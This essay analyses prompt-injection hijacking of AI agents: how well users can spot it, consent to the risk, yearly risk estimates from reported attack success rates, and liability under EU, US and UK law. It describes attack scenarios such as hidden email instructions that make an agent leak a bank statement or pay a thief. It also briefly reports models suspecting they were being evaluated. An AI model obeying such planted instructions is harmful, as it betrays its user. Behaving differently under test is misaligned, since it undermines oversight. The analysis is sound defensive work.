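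Participants improved because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they had not recognised. They reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns when overseeing the agent. Several looked only at the item it had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

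Neither study tests prompt injection. No attacker caused the coding defects, and the dark patterns were designs that could fool a person directly. A bank statement forwarded by a hijacked agent is much easier to recognise as wrong than a missed edge case in Python, and recognising it takes no expertise. But the programmers had the faulty code in front of them and knew it was their job to check it, while the user who asked for a summary would have to look for an action she has no reason to expect. Tang's participants were also watching the agent, and many people use an agent so that they don't have to watch.

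Two papers address this question more directly. *VPI-Bench* (2025) is a benchmark of attacks that place instructions on the screen of an agent operating a computer. It assumes that nobody is supervising the agent, though the researchers concede that a real user might see the malicious message and step in. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which its researchers call the first large-scale empirical study of deception through an agent, examines how susceptible people are "when their trusted delegate turns against them". Such deception overlaps with hijacking, but a person who resists being misled by an agent can still miss something the agent never mentions.

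### Do logs, alerts and confirmations give users a real chance?

A developer could argue, with some justification, that these results are too gloomy because users don't have to rely on the final answer. A good product also keeps a log, warns of suspected attacks and asks before doing anything serious. Some of these safeguards help more than others.

Logs are the weakest protection during an attack because the user usually reads them afterwards, if at all. They are more useful once she suspects something. A sent-mail folder is a kind of log, but the agent can reach it with the access she granted, and the attacks in *VPI-Bench* include getting an agent to delete emails. So a separate history that the agent can't edit is better evidence.

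Alerts are more promising because they make silent failures visible, and the participants in the coding study readily dealt with visible failures. But false alarms are a problem. Operator's monitor flagged about one in 300 harmless screens. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users would learn to dismiss them. An alert that pauses the agent is still worth having, though it works best if someone other than a busy user decides what happens next.

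Confirmations come before the harm, so they offer the best chance of preventing it. The Operator study gives them some support, since participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to approve it. But the study lasted only an hour, and participants received few such requests. Tang and colleagues warn that constant confirmations would be a heavy burden, and that people who can't see what the agent inspected give "blind approvals".

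People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them, a concern known as approval fatigue. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues conducted before their experiment, some regular AI users described approving commands without examining them. One reported checking the system's work at first, but added, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

A high approval rate would not prove that users are fatigued, because most requests should be approved. If one request in 1,000 comes from a hijack, a user who catches every hijack approves 99.9% of requests and a user who approves everything approves 100%, so their approval rates barely differ. A better test would plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them. OpenAI's 92% figure for Operator is how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have, and doesn't cover how people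 answered. A safety case that relies on confirmations needs evidence about both how often the agent asks and how users respond.

The wording of the request matters too. A user who has just asked her agent to deal with her email learns little from "Send the email?", whereas "Send your March bank statement to an address you have never written to?" gives her a real chance to stop it. Ordinary software could fill in the recipient and the attachment from the tool call, so that a hijacked model couldn't misdescribe them. But such confirmations cover only the actions that the developer thought to list, which probably wouldn't include marking an email as read or answering a question.

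So users have some chance to intervene, and developers can improve it, mainly for actions that are rare and easy to recognise as wrong. In less visible attacks like EchoLeak or the hidden deadline, the user may have no chance to intervene, which makes it harder to claim that she accepted the risk.

A malicious user doesn't need these safeguards to know what is going on, because he wrote the request. A fuller report from the agent even helps a fraudster, because he can see which emails went out and which failed. The strangers he targets need a warning, but they never see the agent's reply, its log or its requests for approval.

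## Have users accepted the risk, and how much of it is acceptable?

A developer that can't prevent every hijack may argue that its users knew about the risk and chose the product anyway. This argument has some force for a victim user, who connected her mailbox herself and perhaps clicked past a warning. Its strength depends on what she knew at the time and what else she could have done. The argument doesn't apply to misuse, because the strangers who receive a fraudster's emails didn't choose the product.

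### What it takes to accept a risk

A person consents to a risk only if she knows about it, has a real alternative, and agrees to that particular risk. Under EU data protection law, a person's consent to the use of her data must similarly be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous".

To know about a risk, users have to know roughly how likely it is as well as what could happen. A patient who is told only that an operation can cause an infection can't weigh that risk against the benefit. She needs to know whether infections follow one operation in ten or one in 10,000. Accepting a risk also requires a real alternative, meaning one the user could live with. If a user has to use an agent to keep her job, her agreement shows little about what she thinks of the risk.

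The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Someone who buys a kettle hasn't agreed to an electric shock, even if she knows that appliances are sometimes faulty. Similarly, a user who connects her mailbox to an agent agrees to let it read and send her mail, but she doesn't thereby accept the risk that a stranger will use the agent to do the same. How clicking "I accept" affects her legal position is a separate question.

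### What the warnings cover

Microsoft gives one of the blunter warnings in *Experimental Agentic Features*, its support page for Windows 11 features that let AI agents work with a user's apps and files. The page warns of "cross-prompt injection", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection, in which malicious content in a document or an app's interface could lead an agent to leak data or install malware. The features are off by default. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes Microsoft's advice to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", and PC Gamer reports that a warning also appears during setup.

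This does well on two of the three conditions. Microsoft names the attack and two serious consequences, so a user who turns the features on has agreed to something fairly specific. She also has an alternative, since Windows works without them. But the warning leaves out how often an agent encounters malicious content and how often that content works, and she could hardly "understand the security implications" without that information. Microsoft repeats the warning on its Windows blog and then promises "robust security and privacy controls" that let customers explore the features "confidently", so a reader could reasonably come away worried or reassured.

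When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it told users that hidden instructions could steal data from sites where they were logged in, and it offered a logged-out mode that reduces this risk. That mode works for tasks like comparing fridge prices, but not for help with email, which requires the user to be logged in. In December, OpenAI updated the Atlas agent after its own testers found a new class of injection attacks, and it warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

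Anthropic comes closest to telling users how likely an attack is to work. It advised users in its 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, a browser agent, to keep the agent away from sites with financial, legal or medical information. It later published attack success rates for the same product. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time when it had improved safeguards. The attacker was a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Both figures are shares of attacks, so neither is a user's chance of being hijacked.

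Google relies more on asking users just before the agent takes a sensitive action. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025) describes a browser agent that asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. This consent is more specific than an opt-in given months earlier, because the user can approve a particular payment to a particular shop. But confirmations can't cover attacks that don't trigger a request for one.

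Consent can also go out of date. Suppose a user turns on an agent to look up train times, then connects it to her mailbox six months later. The warning she read was about an agent that could do her little harm. Unless the product warns her again when she connects the mailbox, she hasn't agreed to the added risk.

### One person's click can expose others

Some people exposed to a hijack never see a warning. Microsoft, quoted in California Insider, says that only an administrator can enable the Windows agent setting, and that it then applies to everyone who uses the device, "including other administrators and standard users". On a family computer, one parent can accept the risk for the other parent and the children.

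At work, the employer usually decides whether to accept the risk. It reads the warning, compares the time saved with the risk to its data, and switches the agent on. The employee may not hear about the warning and may not be able to refuse the agent without refusing part of her job. European data protection authorities similarly doubt that employees can freely consent to their employer's use of their personal data, because employees depend on the employer for their pay.

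Most of what a hijacked agent could leak from a work mailbox belongs to the employer, and the employer can fairly accept that part of the risk. It can also pay for monitoring that no individual would buy. But the employer's consent doesn't cover the employee's own losses. The same mailbox may contain her sick notes and a complaint about her manager, and her colleagues may blame her for an email that the agent sent in her name.

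Bystanders have even less say. A friend who writes to the user about his divorce can't tell that an agent will read the letter. Even if he knew, he could avoid the risk only by no longer writing to her.

| | User who opts in | Employee whose employer opts in | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about the risk | Often knows what could happen, but not how likely it is | Only if the employer passes on the warning | Rarely |
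| Has a real alternative | Usually | Often not | Rarely |
| Agrees to this risk | If the warning was specific and is still current | The employer agrees for her | No |
| Gets the benefit | Yes | Shares it with the employer | Rarely |

### Does the user's choice settle the matter?

The best reason to doubt the user's consent is that she can't learn about the risk from experience. A skier learns the risks of skiing by falling, but a user whose agent has been hijacked may get a normal summary and take it as more evidence that the agent is safe. Dziemian and colleagues make the related point that people who don't know about the manipulation are likely to accept its results as legitimate. A user's trust can therefore grow whether or not any attack has succeeded, and after a year she may be more confident than a beginner without being any better informed.

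Unlike the public harmed by misuse, the victim user gets something in return for the risk. Plenty of people pay by card online knowing that thieves steal card numbers, because the convenience is worth it to them. A user might make the same judgement about an agent that saves her an hour a day. Someone who finds a mouse and screen hard to use might gain far more, and accept more risk. If prompt injection can never be fully prevented, as the NCSC's David C suspects, a developer that waited for zero risk would never release the product, and users who would gladly have taken the risk would lose out.

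This is a good argument for allowing some risk, and it doesn't depend on consent. Shops sell kettles although a few will be faulty. Buyers haven't consented to the faults, but they benefit from the kettles, and manufacturers have made dangerous faults rare. But the argument doesn't establish how much risk is too much. A user who would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a hijack each year might turn the product down at one in 20, and her click on "enable" doesn't show which of these risks she would accept.

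The victim user's choice to use the product justifies exposing her to more risk than a bystander, but it can't justify every level of risk, so someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

### Voluntary and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from what society already put up with. He compared an activity's deaths per hour of exposure with its benefit, measured by what people spent on it or what it added to their income. He separated voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, where people judge the risk by their own values, from involuntary ones, such as living with an electricity supply, where a controlling body decides. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities.

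He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit:

R ∝ B³

On this rule, people would accept eight times the risk from an activity that was twice as beneficial.

Starr's method assumes that people find the risks they live with acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues challenged this assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), partly because people may not know the risks they run or have any way to reduce them. Their objection also applies to a developer who might use both of Starr's results to argue that its users should tolerate far more risk than the public does, because they opted in and find the agent very helpful.

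They directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to judge how much risk from each would be acceptable. The members considered most of the current risks too high. The current risks bore little relation to the benefits, but the levels the members judged acceptable rose with the benefit. The members tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, as Starr had found, but also from activities whose risks were familiar, controllable and well known to the people exposed. These qualities tended to occur together, so some of the apparent tolerance for voluntary risk may be tolerance for risk that people understand and control.

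Seventy-six members of one organisation can't represent the public, so their answers are not a sound basis for numerical limits. But the criticism is still a problem for a developer that relies on an opt-in. Skiers choose to take a risk, and they can also see the slope and slow down. Agent users choose to take a risk too, but they don't know how large it is and can do little during an attack they can't see. If skiers accept high risks partly because they can see and control them, it would be wrong to assume that agent users have the same tolerance.

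In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to risks to their health or property. The right can't be absolute, or nobody could drive a car, so he allows exposing a person to risk if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Driving can meet this condition because drivers who endanger one another also each benefit from being able to drive.

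Hansson's test suits hijacks better than Starr's figures do, because it covers property as well as death. The victim user's risk may well meet the test's requirement of advantage, if the agent saves her more than she can expect to lose. It is harder to say whether the system is equitable. If a few users lose their savings while the rest save time and the developer collects subscriptions, most people would want the winners to compensate the losers. A bystander who uses an agent himself is somewhat like a driver, since he imposes the same risk on the people who write to him. A bystander who doesn't use one bears the risk without getting anything in return.

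### Limits that depend on who bears the risk

Regulators in other fields have put numbers on this distinction. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, suggests that a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year is intolerable for most workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", it suggests a limit of one in 10,000 a year. Even below these limits, employers must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The HSE treats a risk of death as broadly acceptable only at around one in a million a year or lower.

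The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, makes an even sharper distinction. It limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, and allows ten times that for workers at neighbouring launch sites. It sets no numerical limit for paying passengers, whom the rules call space flight participants, and Congress has repeatedly extended a moratorium on most rules that would protect them.

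| Who bears the risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| British worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Member of the British public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Worker at a site next to a US launch | 1 in 100,000 per launch |
| Member of the public near a US launch | 1 in 1,000,000 per launch |
| Passenger on a US commercial spacecraft | No number; written consent |

The passenger's consent requires much more than a click. The operator must describe the known hazards in writing, say that others are unknown, give the vehicle's safety record, and explain that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers can ask questions before the flight, then sign a form that names the vehicle and states that they understand the risk and are on board voluntarily. These rules cover all three conditions for consent. They don't change the public's protection, since passengers can't consent for the people below.

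All of these figures concern deaths, or in the FAA's case deaths and serious injuries. In most hijacks, the user would lose money, privacy or time spent dealing with her bank, so there is no reason to copy the numbers. They are more useful as examples of how the same activity can have different limits for different people. An email agent's developer could accept a much higher risk that a hijack exposes the user's own files than that it sends fraudulent messages to everyone she knows.

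Besides limiting the risk to each member of the public, the FAA limits the total number of casualties expected among the public to one in 10,000 per launch. Without the limit on the total, a launch could expose ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk each and be expected to injure or kill ten of them. If there were only a total limit, an operator could put all the permitted risk on one house under the flight path. AI agents can also expose many people to a small risk each or concentrate the risk on a few.

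### From one attack to a year of use

A small chance of success per attack can still add up to many victims. Suppose an agent reads N items a year for its user, including emails, web pages and documents. A share q of them is hostile, and a hostile item hijacks the agent with probability s. The chance that any given item causes a hijack is then qs, and the chance that all N items pass without one is (1 − qs)^N. So the user's risk of at least one hijack in a year is:

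1 − (1 − qs)^N

Here is an example with invented numbers. A user's agent reads 20,000 items a year, or about 55 a day. One item in 10,000 is hostile, so the agent reads about two hostile items a year, and each has a 1% chance of working. The user's yearly risk of a successful attack is about 2%. Among ten million such users, about 198,000 become victims each year. If the developer reduces each hostile item's chance of working to 0.1%, the yearly risk falls to about 0.2%, but about 20,000 users still become victims.

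This version treats every user alike. In practice, attackers would probably target a company's finance director or a journalist with secret sources more often than most users. Suppose that 1% of the ten million users each receive 100 hostile items a year, and the other 99% receive about one each. The average is still two, and s is still 1%.

| | Hostile items a year | Yearly risk | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
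| 100,000 targeted users | 100 each | 63% | 63,000 |
| 9,900,000 other users | About 1 each | 1.0% | 99,500 |
| All users | 2 on average | 1.6% | 163,000 |

The average risk has fallen from 2% to 1.6% because some of the successful attacks now hit the same people more than once. A developer that published only the average could report an improvement even though 100,000 of its users were each more likely than not to be hijacked within a year.

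The choice of limit also changes how good the safeguards have to be. In this example, a developer that promises to keep the average risk below 1% a year needs an s of about 0.57%. If it promises that no user will face a risk above 1%, it needs an s of about 0.01%. The average helps a developer estimate how many victims it will have to help, but someone deciding whether to connect her own mailbox needs to know the risk for people like her.

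A developer could also keep the targeted users below the limit by giving them different settings. For example, a journalist's agent might be able to read her email but not send anything. This would take less work than making every user's agent 57 times harder to hijack, but the developer would have to know who the targets were, and some people become targets suddenly.

### What developers have measured

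System cards report versions of s, and the numbers fell quickly during 2026. In February, according to VentureBeat, an attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its screen succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts without safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker got through at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, VentureBeat reports that single attempts in coding succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

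By July, Claude Opus 5 was resisting attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's tests of browser agents. On a broader benchmark from Gray Swan, the firm behind the Arena competition, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), quotes Anthropic's comparison with other developers' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best of those models, Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

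In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks its models resisted has since risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The remaining 0.21% is close to the 0.2% for Opus 5, but this doesn't show that the models are equally safe, because OpenAI used its own automated attacker and averaged over single attacks.

Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injection attacks, in which the user is the attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for the previous model, which failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. The direct injection figure is therefore the wrong one for a developer to quote when reassuring users about their inboxes, where attacks come from outside content.

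The newest comparison comes from Gray Swan's independent tracker, launched in December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, at 2.3% within 15 attempts, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's models close behind, iAfrica reports. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was far more vulnerable, at 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Opus 5's 2.0% in July would have beaten all of these, so the tests or settings have probably changed, and merging the two sets of results into one ranking would be a mistake.

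Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, but by less than the simple formula predicts. If every attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance, about 3% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts, but the measured figure is 2.0%. For Opus 4.6, 200 independent attempts at 17.8% would succeed practically every time, yet more than a fifth of attacks still failed. Some situations seem to be much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who fails ten times in a hard one is likely to fail again. Users' risk may therefore depend heavily on what they ask their agents to do, which the formula does not account for because it gives every hostile item the same s.

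These results may also overstate or understate the risk to real inboxes. They may overstate it because test attackers are persistent and often skilled, while many real ones will be neither. They may understate it because a model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

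The larger gap is in q. Every attempt in these tests is an attack by design, so the results don't measure how often users encounter one. If s is 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, and we keep the example's invented figures of 20,000 items a year and ten million users, the number of victims depends on q, which nobody outside the firms can check.

| Hostile share q | Yearly risk per user | Victims among ten million users |
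|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 392,000 |

The same excellent test result could mean 400 victims or nearly a thousand times as many. A user who reads it can't tell whether her risk is closer to one in 25,000 or one in 25.

Developers can estimate q better, because their monitors run on real traffic and can count suspected attacks. But the count omits attacks that the monitors miss, which are the ones most likely to have worked. It can also become outdated quickly, because attackers have little reason to fill inboxes with hidden instructions until many people use agents. If a developer halves s while attackers triple q, its users are at greater risk than before, even though the agent has improved.

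## Who is responsible for what a hijacked agent does?

Some users will lose money or privacy to hijacked agents however good the safeguards become, and someone will have to take responsibility for those losses. "Who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who had a duty to prevent it, or who has to pay for it.

Suppose a thief takes a guest's suitcase from a hotel storeroom that the porter forgot to lock. The thief caused the loss and deserves most of the blame. The porter had a duty to lock the door, and his mistake helped cause the loss. The hotel may have to pay although its managers did nothing wrong, and the cost may eventually fall on its insurer, which had nothing to do with the suitcase. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

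These meanings of "responsible" are easy to confuse when an agent is hijacked. A user who connected her mailbox may have helped to cause the hijack without doing anything wrong, and a developer may have to pay for the harm even if it was not at fault.

### The two email cases

| | Caused the harm? | Deserves blame? | Duty to prevent it? | Has to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forwarded bank statement** | | | | |
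| Third-party attacker | Yes | Yes | Must not attack | Yes, if anyone finds him |
| Developer | In part | Only if it neglected known defences | Make the model hard to hijack | Disputed |
| Deployer | In part | Only if it gave the agent needless access or ignored warnings | Limit access, monitor, ask before risky actions | Disputed |
| User | In part, by connecting the mailbox | Rarely | Take ordinary care | Bears the loss unless a rule moves it |
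| **Fraudulent emails** | | | | |
| User | Yes | Yes | Must not commit fraud | Yes |
| Developer | In part | Only if it made fraud easy and did little about it | Train the model to refuse | Rarely |
| Deployer | In part | Only if it ignored signs of abuse | Detect abuse and suspend the account | Rarely |

The fraud case has no separate attacker because the user is the attacker. Neither case has a row for the agent because, although it helped cause the harm, it has no money to pay with. Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, told a panel that liability must fall on a human or on the regulated firm the agent acts for (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*).

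Developers and deployers have different duties because they control different things. A small firm that builds an email assistant on another company's model can't retrain the model to resist prompt injections, but it can stop the assistant from sending attachments to new addresses, which the model's developer can't do.

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless a rule or an agreement shifts it to someone else. The attacker ought to pay, but someone who plants a line of text in an email may be in another country and using a false name. So in practice the dispute is usually between the victim, her bank and the firms behind the agent.

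### Does the attacker's crime excuse the provider?

A provider, meaning the developer, the deployer or both, can point out that a criminal did the damage, a defence courts have heard many times. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a householder's wife left a decorator alone in the house and asked him to shut the front door if he went out. He went to fetch wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable despite the thief's crime, because the reason for shutting the door was to keep thieves out.

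The House of Lords reached the opposite result in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). Vandals set fire to an empty cinema that Littlewoods had bought in Scotland, and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods didn't have to pay the neighbours, because it had had no warning that anyone was likely to start a fire there.

The provider of an email agent is in much the same position toward its user as the decorator was toward his client. The user gave the agent access to her account, and the provider knows that attackers may exploit that access, since developers publish their own figures for how often attacks succeed. The comparison is less clear for bystanders. Like the cinema's neighbours, they have no agreement with the provider, but the provider has had plenty of warning of the danger, unlike Littlewoods.

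The provider's best reply is that the decorator had a working lock, while no developer has an equivalent for prompt injection. If the provider trained its model against attacks, monitored for them and fixed known flaws promptly, a successful hijack is more like a burglary in which the thief got past a good lock, and the decorator would not have been liable for that.

This argument is a good defence against blame. It is a weaker answer to the duty to prevent harm, because a provider that can't reliably stop attackers from fooling an agent can still limit what the agent can access and do. For example, an agent that can summarise email but can't send attachments to strangers won't forward a bank statement to an attacker, even if the attacker fools it.

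The reply does even less to settle who pays. Suppose 0.4% of users suffer a hijack each year, as in an earlier invented example, and each victim loses $2,000. The average cost is $8 per user per year. A provider could add that to the subscription and compensate every victim in full. It would then save money by making hijacks rarer. If the yearly risk were 3.9%, the cost would be $78, and a provider that couldn't afford that would have reason to doubt that its product was safe enough to sell.

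Under a compensation scheme, cautious users would subsidise reckless ones, some users might prefer a cheaper agent without the cover, and the provider would need a way to recognise false claims. These are fair objections to a particular scheme, but they don't show that the unlucky 0.4% should bear all the losses from a product that benefits everyone else.

### What can a victim claim under EU product law?

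The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers took every care. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial software update can bring them under the new rules.

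The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) clarifies in its opening recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, that software counts as a product even if the customer only uses it over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a cybersecurity vulnerability can make it defective.

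Several of the rules could have been written with hijacks in mind:

- **The attacker's part.** A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.
- **The victim's part.** Her own fault can reduce or remove the liability, for instance if she negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.
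- **Warnings.** A manufacturer can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong.
- **Several firms.** If the model and the email product built on it are both defective, she can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, and the firms can settle the shares between themselves.

A victim still has to prove that the agent was defective, and a successful hijack may not be enough. The provider can argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance to an attack that nobody knows how to stop. The provider is less likely to succeed with the defence for defects that science could not yet discover, because prompt injection is well known. That defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not on whether anyone could have fixed it. The existence of a better product, such as a rival's agent that is harder to hijack, doesn't by itself make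 an agent defective.

Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows if her claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This helps her when a hijack left no trace in the agent's reply, because the useful records are probably on the provider's computers.

But the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and the commonest losses from a hijack are mostly outside it.

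| What the hijacked agent does | Does the damage count? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes |
| Deletes files that the user also uses for work | No |
| Causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Sends her bank statement to a stranger | No, though data protection law may help |
| Pays a thief from her bank account | Probably not |

The directive may not cover stolen money. It covers damage to property and its destruction, but money transferred to a thief's account is neither damaged nor destroyed. The recitals also state that pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damaged property, doesn't trigger liability by itself. A manufacturer could therefore owe more if its agent deletes a user's holiday photos than if it empties her savings account. A national court might interpret "property" to include a bank balance, but a victim would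 be unwise to count on it.

For the leaked bank statement, EU data protection law offers a separate route to compensation, which the directive doesn't affect. After hackers took taxpayers' data from Bulgaria's revenue agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a break-in doesn't by itself prove poor security. It also ruled that the organisation must prove it was in no way responsible for the damage, and that the hackers' involvement alone doesn't prove this.

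### Foreseeable misuse and outside attacks in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties to prevent harm and leaves compensation to other laws. For systems it classes as high-risk, it deals with users and outsiders in separate provisions. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition covers honest people who use a system for the wrong job as well as users who intend harm.

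Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hijacker fits this description well, but a user who jailbreaks his own agent is neither unauthorised nor a third party, so a provider would more naturally deal with him under Article 9.

A personal inbox agent would not normally be high-risk, so neither article would protect the user in the bank-statement case. A system that screens job applications would be high-risk. If an applicant hides a line in her CV instructing the system to rank her first, she is an outside attacker under Article 15, and the employer and the other applicants are her victims.

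The high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, after an amendment postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They could then also help victims claim compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

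### A hijacked agent pays 2,000 to a thief

Payment law deals with stolen money more directly. Suppose a user lets her agent pay bills from her bank account, and a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent transfer $2,000 (or £2,000 if she lives in the UK) to the attacker. She notices the next morning and calls her bank.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A consumer who gives proper notice loses at most $500, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. On a $2,000 loss, the bank would then have to bear at least $1,500.

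The answer depends on whether the transfer was unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. She clearly got no benefit, but it is less clear who initiated the transfer.

The bank can argue that the agent made the transfer, using access that she gave it. Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave her card, password or other means of access, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority given. On this view, she loses the whole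 $2,000.

She can answer that the attacker initiated the transfer and that she never gave him access to anything. The FAQs include a similar case that supports her argument. A consumer gives her debit card details to a payment company to use a mobile wallet, and a fraudster hacks into her phone and uses the wallet to take money. That transfer is unauthorised, even though the consumer willingly set up the wallet. An agent with access to the victim's account is a lot like that wallet.

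The bank would reply that the hacker operated the wallet himself, whereas the hijacker only sent an email and the agent did the rest. The wording of the rule doesn't settle this. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that runs the agent is an organisation, so the bank could say that she gave the company her access.

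Her argument seems the better one. The exclusion makes sense for a brother who borrows a card and overspends, because she chose to trust him and can tell the bank when she no longer does. She never chose to trust the hijacker, and she can't warn the bank about someone she doesn't know exists. Some of the people who will argue these cases disagree. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, calls it "largely settled" that a user who hands her credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows. That is too confident when an outsider has hijacked the agent. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more careful and warns that the limits on consumers' losses "may not apply" when agents are involved. The association speaks for banks, which would save money if the limits didn't apply, but it presents this as a gap that could hurt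 consumers.

The rules differ for credit cards and commercial payments. If the agent used a credit card, the issuer could argue that the agent had apparent authority, meaning that it reasonably looked authorised. According to Mondaq's briefing, this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A small business whose agent sent the money would be worse off than a consumer. State laws on commercial payment orders generally let a bank hold a customer to a payment nobody authorised, if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith.

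Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank's record that it authenticated the payment doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised it.

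A second set of rules, in force since October 2024, covers people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment themselves. Banks must reimburse consumers for most such transfers between UK accounts, up to £85,000, and may deduct up to £100. If the attacker had phoned the user and persuaded her to send £2,000, she would normally get at least £1,900 back.

A hijack could fall outside both the rules on unauthorised payments and the rules on scams. The bank might say that the payment was authorised because the user set up the agent to pay on her behalf, and that the scam rules don't apply because the attacker deceived the agent, not her. Each argument has some basis in the wording of the rules, but together they would leave her worse off than if the attacker had deceived her directly, which can't be what anyone intended.

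| How a bank or court classifies the payment | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| US: unauthorised, and reported in time | Up to $500 |
| US: the agent exceeded the authority she gave it | $2,000 |
| UK: unauthorised | Up to £35 |
| UK: a scam that deceived her into paying | Up to £100 |
| UK: authorised, and nobody deceived her | £2,000 |

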